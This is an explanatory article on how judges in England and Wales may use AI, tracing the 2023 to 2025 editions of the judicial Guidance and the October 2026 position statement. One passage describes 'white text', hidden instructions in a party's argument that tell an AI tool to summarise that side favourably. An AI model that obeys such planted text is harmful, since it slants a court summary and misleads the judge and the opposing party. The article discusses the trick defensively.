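# Judges' use of AI in England and Wales: from the 2023 guidance to the October 2026 position statement

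## The judges, the four documents and how they fit together

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published a short *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the statement, the courts will adopt AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with testing and safeguards. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued it and called the approach "cautious but positive".

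Judges had written advice on AI before the position statement. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) on 12 December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. The Guidance is for all judicial office holders in the courts and tribunals, including judges, tribunal members and magistrates. The position statement did not replace it, so a reader who wants to know what a judge may do with a chatbot needs both the statement and the October 2025 edition of the Guidance.

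### The judges and the government bodies

The Guidance covers the judicial office holders for whom either the Lady Chief Justice or the Senior President of Tribunals is responsible. The Lady Chief Justice heads the judiciary and is President of the Courts of England and Wales. Baroness Carr of Walton-on-the-Hill has held the office since October 2023 and is the first woman in the role, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Dame Sue Carr sworn in as Lady Chief Justice*. The Senior President of Tribunals leads the judges and members of the tribunals, which decide disputes over matters such as immigration, tax and social security. Sir Keith Lindblom held that post in April 2025. Lord Justice Dingemans had taken over by the summer of 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lady Chief Justice, Master of the Rolls, Heads of Division*.

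The Master of the Rolls ranks next in seniority after the Lady Chief Justice. He presides over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and is Head of Civil Justice, whose duties include overseeing the work of judges in around 140 county courts. He also chairs the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which develops the rules for civil cases. Sir Geoffrey Vos held the office during all three editions of the Guidance. He announced that he would retire on 31 October 2026 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary*, 2026).

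The Ministry of Justice is the government department responsible for the courts system, and His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is the government agency that runs the courts and tribunals from day to day. The Judicial Office's staff support the senior judiciary, and judges have to tell the office if they accidentally disclose confidential information to a chatbot.

Ministers do not write the judges' AI policy. In November 2025 a parliamentary question asked what the Justice Secretary was doing to ensure that judges' use of AI was safe, transparent and non-discriminatory. In reply, Sarah Sackman, a minister of state at the Ministry of Justice, pointed to the judiciary's constitutional independence and to the procedures and policies it had set up for itself (Sackman, 2025, *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*). But judges work on official laptops, and the staff who work with them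 need HMCTS approval to use AI on those laptops, so neither side can introduce the technology alone. The position statement deals with that shared work.

### Sir Colin Birss

Birss has been lead judge for AI since 2023, when the first edition of the guidance came out. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*, he began his career at the Bar in 1990 and became a senior barrister ("took Silk") in 2008. He became a deputy chair of the Copyright Tribunal in 2009, a specialist circuit judge in 2010 and a High Court judge in the Chancery Division in 2013. The 2010 post was in the Patents County Court (New Law Journal, *Birss becomes second in command*, 2020), so he had years of experience with technical disputes before he took charge of AI policy.

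In January 2021 Birss joined the Court of Appeal and became Deputy Head of Civil Justice, helping the Master of the Rolls lead the civil judges of the county court. Birss still held that post when the April and October 2025 editions came out, which is why lawyers writing about them refer to "Lord Justice Birss" or "Birss LJ". According to the government's *Appointment of the Chancellor of the High Court* (2025), Birss became Chancellor on 1 November 2025, the day after the October edition appeared. The Chancellor is one of the most senior judges in the country and at that time ran the Business and Property Courts day to day.

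A reorganisation of the High Court then changed Birss's title. The new Business and Property Division came into being on 1 October 2026, with the Chancellor as its president, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Lady Chief Justice and Lord Chancellor modernise the High Court*. Birss issued the position statement eight days later, as President of the Business and Property Division. At the beginning of November 2026 Birss became Master of the Rolls, and so head of civil justice, an appointment the King had approved in July. Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI* confirmed the move on 9 November and still described Birss as lead judge for AI.

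### Generative AI and hallucination

Nearly everything in the four documents concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in answer to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. They run on large language models, which have learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A chatbot composes its answer by making that prediction over and over.

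The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) tells judges that a public chatbot produces the most likely combination of words given its data and the question, rather than retrieving answers from an authoritative legal database. The resulting answer may be false. The data can also be a poor fit for the court in question, because the models often rely heavily on American and historic legal material.

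A hallucination is false output that an AI system presents as fact. Courts worry most about invented cases. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, year, court and number, so a model trained on thousands of real ones can easily produce a correctly formatted citation to a judgment that does not exist. The glossary in the Guidance defines hallucinations more widely, as any incorrect or misleading results, and attributes them to causes that include insufficient or biased training data and the statistical nature of the models. The wider definition is sensible because it also covers real cases cited for the wrong principle. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but finding this second kind of error requires reading the judgment.

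The judiciary warned in the December 2023 edition of the guidance that AI tools may make up cases, citations and quotations, but did not add "hallucination" to the glossary until April 2025. In October 2025 it used the term in the rules themselves and added that the sources an AI tool cites to support its answer may also be hallucinated.

### Four documents in three years

| Date | Document | Who issued or signed it | Whom it addresses |
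|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | Guidance, first edition | The judiciary as a body; the text carries no individual signatures | Judicial office holders, their clerks and other support staff |
| 14 April 2025 | Guidance, second edition | Baroness Carr, Sir Geoffrey Vos, Sir Keith Lindblom and Lord Justice Birss signed the announcement | As before, now also naming judicial assistants and legal advisers and officers |
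| 31 October 2025 | Guidance, third edition | The judiciary as a body, with an accompanying statement from Birss | As in April 2025 |
| 9 October 2026 | Position statement | Birss, as lead judge for AI | Senior judges working with the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice |

The December 2023 edition set the pattern for the two that followed. It was meant to help judicial office holders by setting out the main risks of AI, ways to reduce them and examples of possible uses. The advice came under seven headings: understanding the technology, confidentiality, accuracy, bias, security, personal responsibility, and the possibility that people appearing in court had used AI themselves. The spread of public chatbots almost certainly prompted the guidance, though the judiciary cited no single event. It gives ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Chat as examples, and warns that people without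 lawyers were already using such tools to prepare their cases. No AI tool built for the courts existed yet. The judiciary said one might arrive, and told judges in the meantime to assume that any AI tool could make public whatever they typed into it.

One reason for a new edition in April 2025 was that judges now had a private AI tool. Microsoft had put its assistant, Copilot Chat, on judges' official devices in an ordinary software update, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) of 14 April introduced it. In the announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance*, the four signatories also cited AI's growing accessibility and relevance in the courts and tribunals. The new edition added a section on Copilot Chat, seven glossary entries to the original six, fuller warnings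 about misinformation and poor data, and an instruction to tell litigants that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

Guidance like this goes out of date quickly. The April 2025 edition still gave "Google Bard" as an example of a public chatbot, more than a year after Google renamed it Gemini. The judiciary corrected the name that October.

The October 2025 edition came only six and a half months after the previous one. (The judiciary's website also has a copy dated 8 October with the same rules, but contemporary reports give the issue date as 31 October.) Commentators connected it with a run of false citations. EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, written for immigration lawyers, reported that a barrister had recently misled the Upper Tribunal by citing a Court of Appeal judgment that ChatGPT had made up. The tribunal responded with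 its own guidance and a stern warning to lawyers. Two more cases involving non-existent judgments in the same tribunal came to light in the week of the new edition. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) also linked the edition to the trouble that hallucinations had lately been causing judges.

The connection is plausible, although the judiciary did not give it as a reason in the text. Vos had spoken about the danger that same month, comparing AI to a chain saw or a helicopter, useful or very dangerous depending on who is using it. Several changes in the October 2025 edition also fit. It added a warning about "white text" (hidden instructions in a document that a computer will detect but a human reader will not), a rule that judges must always read the underlying documents, and advice to check the results of legal research against authoritative sources. Hogan Lovells'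 *Judicial AI guidance updated* treated the changes as a refinement of the earlier advice. That seems right, because most of the April 2025 wording survived, although the judiciary merged the heading on security into the one on responsibility and dropped the section on Copilot Chat.

The position statement had a different origin. In the meantime, the judiciary had been running pilots, limited trials of AI tools in controlled conditions, on tasks such as summarising and transcribing. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), a report for the news site Legal Futures, quoted the position statement: "Lessons learnt from these pilots have shaped this statement." The Ministry of Justice was also planning to test AI assistants that would analyse case material and carry out legal research for judges in criminal cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: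 Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. It is unclear whether that plan hastened the position statement, but it shows why the judges wanted written terms for working with the Ministry. The position statement added to the Guidance a set of conditions for the institution: approved tools, pilots before wider use, and a steering group to oversee both.

All four documents include, in almost the same words, a commitment that anyone using AI for the judiciary must do so only in ways consistent with the judiciary's duty to "protect the integrity of the administration of justice". This commitment appears in the introduction to the Guidance and at the start of the core principles in the position statement.

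### Advice to judges, terms for the institution

The Guidance helps individual judges decide how to use AI in their own work, while the position statement covers the adoption of AI and the arrangements around it: training, pilots, governance, communications and transparency. For example, a county court judge might wonder whether to let an AI tool summarise a long file of documents. The October 2025 edition of the Guidance describes summarising as a potentially useful task, but the judge would need to check the summary and still read the documents. If HMCTS wanted to offer every judge a transcription tool, the senior judges discussing the offer would turn to the position statement.

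The scope clause presents the position statement as a guide for senior judges "working with" the Judicial Office, HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice. The statement sets out for the Ministry what the judges expect before an AI tool comes into judicial work. It is not framed as an order to the Ministry, and the judiciary would have no obvious power to give one.

The position statement "complements, and does not overlap with" the Guidance, according to its opening paragraph, which links to the October 2025 edition as the latest. That edition therefore remains in force, and the position statement withdraws none of its advice.

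The claim that the Guidance and the position statement do not overlap is harder to accept, because some of the position statement's more detailed rules, as carried in two press reports, apply directly to individual judges. In the passage that Rose quoted, the responsible judicial office holder must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. The Guidance's rule on accuracy addresses the same issue in weaker terms. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, which paraphrases the position statement, reports that judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes. Yet much of the October 2025 edition of the Guidance is advice on using public AI tools safely, for instance by entering only information that is already in the public domain.

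The position statement's rule on approved tools can be reconciled with the Guidance's advice on public tools in two ways. The rule may govern only what the institution supplies, leaving judges free to put general questions to a public chatbot. Or it may govern every judge, in which case the advice on public tools is now out of date for judicial work and useful mainly for other purposes. The words "for judicial purposes" favour the second reading. If that reading is correct, the Guidance needs another revision, because a judge who read only the October 2025 edition would think the rules were more permissive than they are under the position statement.

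### What force the documents have

Neither document is legislation, a rule of court or a practice direction, which is a formal instruction that supplements the court rules. The judiciary's website files the April 2025 announcement under "Practice Guidance", and the tone of the Guidance mostly suits that label. It offers "suggestions" for reducing risk and lists some tasks as "not recommended". But some of its wording is firmer. Judges "must" check the accuracy of an AI tool's output before relying on it, and since October 2025 they "must always" read the underlying documents. These requirements read as professional standards that senior judges expect their colleagues to meet, which fits Sackman's description of the judiciary's AI rules as its own "procedures and policies".

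No edition of the Guidance lists a penalty for a judge who ignores it. The closest provision is a duty to report any unintentional disclosure of confidential or private information to a leadership judge and the Judicial Office. A disclosure that involves personal data counts as a data incident. Staff are under somewhat tighter control, since those using a laptop from HMCTS or the Ministry need a service manager's approval before they use AI tools in their work for a judge. Rose and Scottish Legal News report that the position statement makes judges who use AI output fully accountable, but neither mentions a sanction.

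Any consequence would have to come from the general law. A party who discovered that a judge had relied on an invented case could appeal, as for any other legal error, and could complain about the judge's conduct through the ordinary disciplinary process. An appeal court would consider whether the decision was wrong or the procedure unfair. Departure from the Guidance might help to show that, but would not by itself overturn a judgment. Discovering that the judge had relied on an invented case is also not easy, because judges have no general duty to describe the research behind their decisions.

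Lawyers have a professional obligation to ensure that the material they put before a court is accurate, and the Upper Tribunal's warning shows that judges are prepared to enforce it. For judges, the system relies instead on personal responsibility, training and the authority of the people who issued the documents. If the judiciary wanted binding rules on AI in civil cases, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which Birss has chaired since November 2026, would be the natural body to make them.

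## Which tasks AI may do and which stay with the judge

Each edition of the Guidance has two short lists near the end, one of "potentially useful tasks" for generative AI and one of "tasks not recommended". The judiciary has changed them very little since 2023. In the position statement, Birss instead sets out the parts of a judge's job that AI may not take over, whatever the task.

### The two lists in the Guidance

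The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's December 2023 guidance listed three useful tasks for AI and two that it advised against. Both revisions kept those five headings.

| Task | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising large bodies of text | Useful, with care to ensure the summary is accurate | No change | No change to the list, but a new rule elsewhere that judges "must always read the underlying documents" |
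| Writing presentations | Useful, for example to suggest topics | No change | No change |
| Administrative work | Useful for composing emails and memoranda | Adds summarising and prioritising emails, and transcribing and summarising meetings | No change |
| Legal research | Not recommended for finding new information the judge cannot verify; possibly useful as a reminder | No change | Adds a check of final material against "maintained authoritative legal sources" |
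| Legal analysis | Not recommended, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" | No change | No change |

The list of useful tasks changed only once, in April 2025, when the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary widened the entry on administrative work. That edition also introduced Copilot Chat, and the two changes are probably connected. Judges' inboxes are full of confidential material, so the rule against giving private information to public chatbots largely ruled out using one to sort emails. Copilot Chat removed that obstacle because it was a private assistant on the judge's own device.

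The advice against using AI for legal research covers only searches for new information that the judge cannot verify independently. A judge who half remembers a Court of Appeal decision about moving a child abroad can reasonably ask an AI tool for its name, because the judge will recognise the right answer. A judge new to pension law who asks for the leading cases cannot check the answer this way. Since October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has told judges to look the case up in a proper legal source even when they recognise the answer.

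The judiciary's own secure tools may not be much help with research either. In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg quotes a part-time judge who found the judges' version of Copilot "not very adept" and worse at finding sources of law than the big commercial models. Even so, Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice's planned trial of AI assistants in the Crown Court includes legal research. The trial can be consistent with the Guidance, because a tool that searched an authoritative legal database and linked to every judgment it cited would avoid many of the judiciary's objections to public chatbots.

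The advice on legal analysis rests entirely on the claim that "the current public AI chatbots" do not reason convincingly. The judiciary has repeated this claim word for word since 2023, although the chatbots have changed a great deal, and it is out of date as a description of the best public models in late 2026. Vos (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech he gave in Edinburgh in April, that events had already largely disproved the sceptics who thought AI would never be useful or would never stop inventing cases. The claim also covers only public chatbots, so a judge has to guess whether the advice applies to a private tool.

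The two lists leave out much of what a judge might want from AI, including drafting a judgment, building a chronology, proofreading and removing names from a judgment before publication. For these tasks, the judge has to rely on the general rules, particularly a passage about preparing judgments that appears in all three editions. It describes generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool", provided the judge follows the rest of the Guidance, but the judiciary has never defined "secondary".

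### From advice to a bar

The position statement partly defines what stays with the judge. Scottish Legal News reports that, under the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The outcome is who wins and what order the court makes. Reasoning is how the judge gets from the facts and the law to that outcome. Assessing evidence means deciding which witnesses to believe and how much weight to give a document. Discretion is the choice the law leaves to the judge, such as whether to postpone a hearing or who should pay the costs.

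The case for advising judges against using AI for a task weakens as the software improves, but a bar on AI performing a function applies however good the software is. A judge who ignores the advice and does legal research with a chatbot takes a risk, but nothing has gone wrong if the judge checks the result and it is right. A judge who lets AI choose between two witnesses has breached the bar, even if the choice was correct and any appeal court would have agreed with it.

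Whether a use of AI breaches the bar also doesn't depend on which of the Guidance's lists the task is on. The Guidance lists summarising as a useful task, but a judge who decided a case from a summary alone would have let AI displace the assessment of evidence. A judge who uses AI to recall the name of a familiar case has given up none of the reasoning, even though the Guidance discourages using AI for legal research. So for any use of AI, a judge now has to ask whether the tool is good enough at the task and whether they are still assessing the evidence and reasoning for themselves.

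The Guidance already contained part of this prohibition. All three editions make judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and the term "secondary tool" implies that the judge is the primary decision-maker. In October 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added that AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence", which is very close to the position statement's prohibition a year later on displacing the assessment of evidence.

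But a judge can be responsible for a decision without having made it, as a minister is responsible for letters that civil servants write. Under the Guidance alone, a judge could have read the file, asked an AI tool for a decision with reasons, checked every citation, agreed with the result and signed it. This would have gone against the section on legal analysis, which was only advice, but arguably would not have broken the firmer rules on accuracy, reading and responsibility. The position statement rules it out. It mostly restates the rule judges already had on evidence, but for outcomes, reasoning and discretion it turns what nearly everyone assumed into an express rule for the first time.

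The scope of the rule depends on what "displace" means. AI has plainly displaced the judge's reasoning if it writes the only analysis of a legal point, but not if it suggests a counter-argument that the judge considers and rejects. Between these is a wide range of cases in which the judge has thought about the matter but started from something the AI wrote.

### How Birss uses AI

Birss told the City of London Law Society on 22 April 2026 that judges "are not prohibited from using AI" and that each judge decides whether to use it. He said the content of a judgment remains the judge's "full and sole responsibility". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published the speech as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026).

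When he has finished writing a judgment, Birss gives it to the secure Copilot on his computer and asks it to identify any internal inconsistencies, a use that was new even to him. He called the results "remarkably effective". He does not always agree with the suggestions, but he has clarified the wording of draft judgments because of them.

He also described how judges use AI to anonymise judgments, especially in family cases, where the court often cannot publish its decision without hiding the family's identity. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the AI tool suggests what to take out, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Names are easy to remove, but a combination of other details can also reveal who a family is, which lawyers call jigsaw identification. Some judges told Birss that the tool had found such combinations. A judge who has worked on a case for weeks may well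 overlook them because no single detail looks sensitive.

His other two examples were more routine. He uses Copilot to find things in his old emails and files without a word search, and the judiciary, HMCTS and the Ministry were looking at an in-house transcription tool.

The evidence for all this is the experience of Birss and some colleagues. Birss gave no figures for how often the suggestions are wrong or how many real inconsistencies the tool misses. The lack of figures matters less for these uses, since a bad suggestion wastes a minute of the judge's time and a missed inconsistency leaves the judgment no worse than before. A missed detail in an anonymised judgment is more serious, because a judge who trusted the tool to find everything could reveal a child's identity.

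In both uses that touch a judgment, the judge uses AI after deciding the case and writing the reasons. Birss seems to regard that order as important. In May 2026 he hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). But he does not object in principle to AI-written text in a judgment. According to Rozenberg, he put a paragraph written by AI into one of his own judgments more than two and a half years before the speech, and so before the first edition of the Guidance. He was probably the first senior judge to do so.

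### A family judge with five requests

In an invented case, a family judge has to decide whether a nine-year-old girl should spend weekends with her father. The mother says that he used to control her money and her phone, and he denies it. The file is 700 pages long. The judge has the secure version of Copilot, so neither the choice of tool nor confidentiality is a problem. The judge would like Copilot to build a chronology, summarise the mother's witness statement, check the draft judgment for contradictions, anonymise it and draft the reasons.

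Judges are clearly allowed to use Copilot to check and anonymise a draft judgment. By then the judge has heard the evidence, reached a decision and written it down. Copilot might point out that the judge accepted the mother's account of the phone in paragraph 14 but called it unproven in paragraph 31. It only identifies the inconsistency. The judge has to work out which paragraph is wrong, and may find that the fault lies in the decision and not just the wording. For the published version, Copilot might suggest removing the name of the village and the fact that the father is its only vet. The judge can refuse, but is responsible if a neighbour then recognises the family.

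Judges may also use AI to prepare the chronology. The Guidance does not mention chronologies, but putting dated events in order is close to summarising, and the judiciary has tried AI on the task in its pilots. Events that the parties dispute need more care. An entry such as "March 2024: mother alleges that father took her phone (statement, paragraph 9)" directs the judge to the evidence. If the entry drops "alleges" and reads "March 2024: father takes mother's phone", it presents the allegation as a finding of fact before the hearing starts.

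A judge clearly may not have Copilot draft the reasons by giving it the file and asking who should win and why. Copilot would then be deciding the outcome and supplying the reasoning, even if the judge read its answer carefully afterwards.

A judge might instead decide the case, dictate a page of findings with a reason for each, and ask Copilot to turn the page into a readable judgment. Whether AI may do this is uncertain. Copilot would only be putting the judge's own reasoning into prose. But judges often discover while writing that a conclusion does not hold up, and a fluent draft can hide a gap in the reasoning by supplying a link that the judge never had in mind. A cautious judge would write the reasons first and use Copilot afterwards, as Birss does.

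Summarising a witness statement is the hardest of the five cases to classify. Summarising is the first entry on the October 2025 list of useful tasks, but the same edition still requires the judge to read the statement, and under the October 2026 position statement AI may not displace the assessment of evidence. Any summary involves some assessment, because it requires choosing what to leave out.

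Suppose the mother wrote that she thought the father took her phone that week, though it might have been after Easter. A summary could easily shorten this to "he took her phone that week", which removes the uncertainty that the father's barrister was going to ask her about. Or suppose the statement describes thirty incidents, none of them serious alone. A summary that keeps only the worst three loses the repetition, and an allegation of controlling behaviour may depend on that repetition. A judge who checked the summary only for invented facts would probably miss both problems.

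The order of reading also matters. A judge who reads a witness statement first and later uses the summary to find a passage has assessed the evidence unaided, whereas one who starts with the summary will read the statement with the summary's emphasis in mind. Both have read the underlying document, as the Guidance requires, and it would be very hard to show that AI had displaced the second judge's assessment. The safest reading of the two documents together is that a judge may use a summary of evidence to find or remember things, but should not read the summary of a disputed account before the account itself.

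On that reading, the summary saves less time than a judge might hope, and almost none on a twelve-page statement. Judges are most tempted to skip the originals when a summary would save a great deal of time, as with several thousand phone messages, but the October 2025 rule on reading has no exception for bulky material.

### The dispute over AI judges

All of this concerns what AI may do while a human judge decides the case. In the months before the position statement, senior judges also debated publicly whether some cases need a human judge at all.

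Vos went furthest, saying in Edinburgh that basic economics now made it "inevitable" that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expected dedicated programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. Courts would use them only with the parties' agreement at first, but agreement would soon become automatic once people saw how much faster and cheaper the programs were. His example was personal injury compensation, which a group of French academics had recently recommended as a field for algorithms. If a machine had access to every relevant recent award, the sum due could be largely a matter of calculation.

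Vos said people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after Parliament had carefully debated and changed the law. He thought human judges would surely still be needed for final appeals about a person's basic rights. He also listed legal obstacles, including the right under the European Convention on Human Rights to an "independent and impartial tribunal". A machine may or may not qualify as one. He warned that courts with large backlogs might adopt machine decisions without asking whether they suited the cases.

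The consent condition is a weaker safeguard when human hearings are slow. If a hearing takes a year and an AI decision takes a day, a claimant who needs the money will agree to the AI decision. Vos predicted this when he said that acceptance would become automatic. Such consent mostly reflects the delay and is little evidence that the claimant thinks a machine should decide the case.

In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims, because a litigant in person can now get basic legal advice and a passable statement of claim from a chatbot for little or no money. Court staff and judges need far longer to read what a chatbot writes than the seconds it takes to write it. Lord Briggs thinks raising court fees to hold back the claims would be wrong, and taxpayers are unlikely to pay for many more civil judges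 while the criminal courts have their own backlog. Using AI for summaries, early research and spelling would help, but not nearly enough to handle the extra claims.

Briggs argued that whether to replace the judge in some cases is a "democratic question" about what the public wants and is prepared to pay for, and that judges should not decide it. He guessed that most taxpayers would let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human if they stood to lose their liberty, their home or access to their children. He expected the line between the two kinds of case to move over time.

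Even if AI did not replace judges, he thought a system might soon work through a whole case and write the first draft of the judgment, leaving the judge to approve the plan and review the draft. He worried that the parties might then not be getting the human decision they expected, and that a judge who only reviewed drafts might lose the skill to write one. The worry has some basis in current practice. A tax tribunal judge had already stated in a 2025 decision that he used AI to help produce it, although that is much less than handing over the whole process.

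Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, rejected AI judges outright in a *Daily Telegraph* article of June 2026. He accepted that AI could be invaluable for managing material in complex fraud cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But he argued that judging "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", because it also involves impression and moral and emotional response, and that a machine cannot empathise with people's failings. He added that people will accept losing to a machine less readily than losing to a human being.

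Sumption's claim about empathy is strongest where the judge has to assess people, as in the invented family case, and weakest where the law leaves little to judgment, as with a fixed sum owed under a clear contract. His claim about acceptance is a prediction, and Vos predicted nearly the opposite, that younger people do not share older lawyers' hostility to quick and cheap decisions by machine. Neither man offered survey evidence for his prediction, and a good poll of people who had lost a case would be better evidence than either man's impression.

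The best evidence on what sitting judges think of AI comes from Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), who ran focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. *How does the UK judiciary perceive AI for judicial work?*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the others as one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the County Court. According to the Law Gazette, the researchers held the sessions in January 2025 at the Supreme Court, at the Royal Courts of Justice and online, and guaranteed the judges anonymity.

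The judges thought that justice was based on human reasoning and that a human decision could give people dignity and a sense of closure, particularly in cases about children. But not all of them opposed AI decisions. They discussed using AI to draft initial judgments, suggest settlement amounts and, for some types of small case, resolve the whole dispute. Judges in the higher courts wanted to write their own judgments, while those in busy lower courts saw room for AI to help. The judges were cautious about letting AI set out the facts in the lower courts, but thought it could do more of this on appeal, where a court has already found the facts. Their caution is consistent with the problem with the mother's witness statement. Their concerns included false citations, faulty summaries and the loss of skills among junior judges.

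Twelve volunteers cannot represent the whole judiciary, as Whittaker acknowledges. The imbalance between courts is a bigger problem than the number. Only one County Court judge took part, although the County Court and the tribunals hear the small, routine disputes at the centre of this debate. The finding that busy lower courts are more open to AI therefore rests on very few people. The study also predates most of the judiciary's experience with Copilot Chat. According to the Law Gazette, it proposes a randomised trial of AI tools. Such a trial would produce much better evidence than more focus groups.

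For now, the position statement requires a human judge to decide every case, as Sumption argued. Sumption said "never" to machine decisions, but the judiciary will keep its approach under review as the technology develops. As reported, the bar has no exception for small claims or for parties who agree to a machine decision, so the first stage that Vos predicted cannot begin in these courts while the statement stands. Vos wanted legislation first in any case, and Parliament could pass it whatever the judges publish.

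Birss is more fairly seen as keeping things as they are until the public, through Parliament, decides otherwise, though Briggs might object that a judge has now answered a question he thinks belongs to the public. Briggs himself had called for "red lines" to protect the human contribution. Briggs's worry about the judge as reviewer is still unanswered. A judge who only checked and approved AI drafts could fully meet the position statement's rule on verifying output. Only the bar on displacing judicial reasoning could rule this out, and Birss has not yet said publicly whether an AI first draft counts as displacing it.

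## Checking AI output and telling the parties that AI was used

All three editions of the Guidance make judges personally responsible for material issued in their name and require any information from an AI tool to be checked before anyone relies on it. Neither rule's wording has changed since December 2023.

In October 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary strengthened the warnings around these rules. It added that wrong answers "are not infrequent", and it gave white text, which is invisible on the page, as a reason why personal responsibility matters. A party could use white text to hide an instruction in a written argument for any AI tool to describe that side's case favourably. A judge who copied the tool's summary into a judgment would be responsible for the slant, even though someone else had planted it. Reading the argument would not reveal the hidden text, but it might show the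 judge that the summary was too favourable.

### From "checked" to "reviewed, verified and approved"

The position statement requires the responsible judicial office holder to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work". The office holder "remains fully accountable", in the words Rose quotes. Much of this only makes the older rule clearer. It is hard to see a practical difference between being personally responsible for a judgment and being fully accountable for it, and a judge who properly checked a fact under the Guidance was already verifying it.

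But the position statement is stricter because it requires the judge to do the checking. The Guidance doesn't specify who must check, so a judge could reasonably ask a judicial assistant to look up every citation in an AI-written research note, though the judge would still be responsible if the assistant missed one. Read literally, the position statement requires a judge to go through a Copilot summary even if an assistant has already corrected it against the file.

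The position statement's rule also covers more material, because it applies to "output", while the Guidance's rule is about the accuracy of "information". Checking accuracy suits a statement about the law or the facts, but it isn't enough for a redacted document, where everything left may be accurate even if the tool failed to remove the name of a child's school. "Output" covers the redacted document, as well as a plain-English version of a judgment or a list of emails in order of urgency.

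In his April 2026 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Birss gave a good reason for checking every output and not just testing each tool once. He said AI systems "will not answer the same question in the same way every time". A thorough test of a calculator gives good grounds for trusting its next answer, but an AI tool that has summarised ninety-nine witness statements correctly may still leave a crucial "not" out of the hundredth.

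### A summary, a transcript and a redaction

Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports a definition of "review", "verify" or "approve". In ordinary usage, to review something is to look through it, to verify it is to compare it with a reliable source, and to approve it is to decide that it is fit for a particular use. How much work these steps take depends heavily on the AI output.

| Output | Review | Verify | Approve |
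|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a witness statement | Read the whole summary | Compare it with the statement, looking for omissions as well as inventions | Decide whether it is good enough to find passages with, or to go into the judgment |
| Transcript of a hearing | Read it for gaps and nonsense | Listen to the recording | Accept it as a record to rely on or quote |
| Redacted judgment | Look at each deletion | Read what remains for anything that could still identify someone | Release it for publication |

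Reviewing an AI summary can feel like verifying it. But a judge cannot tell from a clear, well-organised summary whether anything is missing, and can find omissions only by checking it against the original statement.

A transcript is harder to check because the source is audio. If a witness said "I didn't see him" and the transcript has "I did see him", the error isn't visible from the text. The judge may remember the answer or have a note of it, but will have forgotten many answers after a four-day trial. People speak roughly 9,000 words an hour, so a tool that got 99% of words right would make about 90 mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, but finding them all would take at least an hour of listening for each hour recorded.

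A judge who sits for five hours a day cannot spend another five checking the transcript against the recording. A sensible judge would check only the passages that matter to the decision, which is good practice but hard to call verifying the whole output. The rule probably has to mean that judges verify only the parts of the transcript they use in their judicial work. It would then not cover a transcript that only the parties use.

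By going through a redaction tool's list of suggestions, a judge can see where the tool would remove too much, but not what it has missed. To find those omissions, the judge has to read the finished version as a curious neighbour would. This takes fairly little work when the document is the judge's own judgment, which is rarely very long and which the judge knows well. It would take far more work for a bundle of somebody else's medical records.

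### The cost of a full check

Vos expects AI to "speed up legal and judicial work" and to make justice cheaper. Under this rule, it can do so only if checking a piece of work is quicker than doing it.

Most of the time spent on a summary goes on reading the papers. Suppose the judge with the 700-page family file reads a page in two minutes, would need four hours to write a summary unaided, and needs one hour to check Copilot's summary against the papers. The reading takes about 23 hours either way, so Copilot cuts the whole job from about 27 hours to 24, a saving of 11%. A judge who skipped the reading and skimmed the summary for an hour would save 26 hours. These figures are invented, but for any long file the large saving comes from leaving out the reading that the October 2025 edition says judges must "always" do.

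Other tasks are quicker to check. A judge can check a chronology fairly quickly if each entry gives a page number, but still needs to know the file to find events that the tool left out. Checking a suggested contradiction between two paragraphs of a draft takes a minute, whereas finding it without AI might take an afternoon. Under the rule on checking, AI can therefore still save plenty of time, but much less on the bulk summarising that the Guidance lists first among useful tasks.

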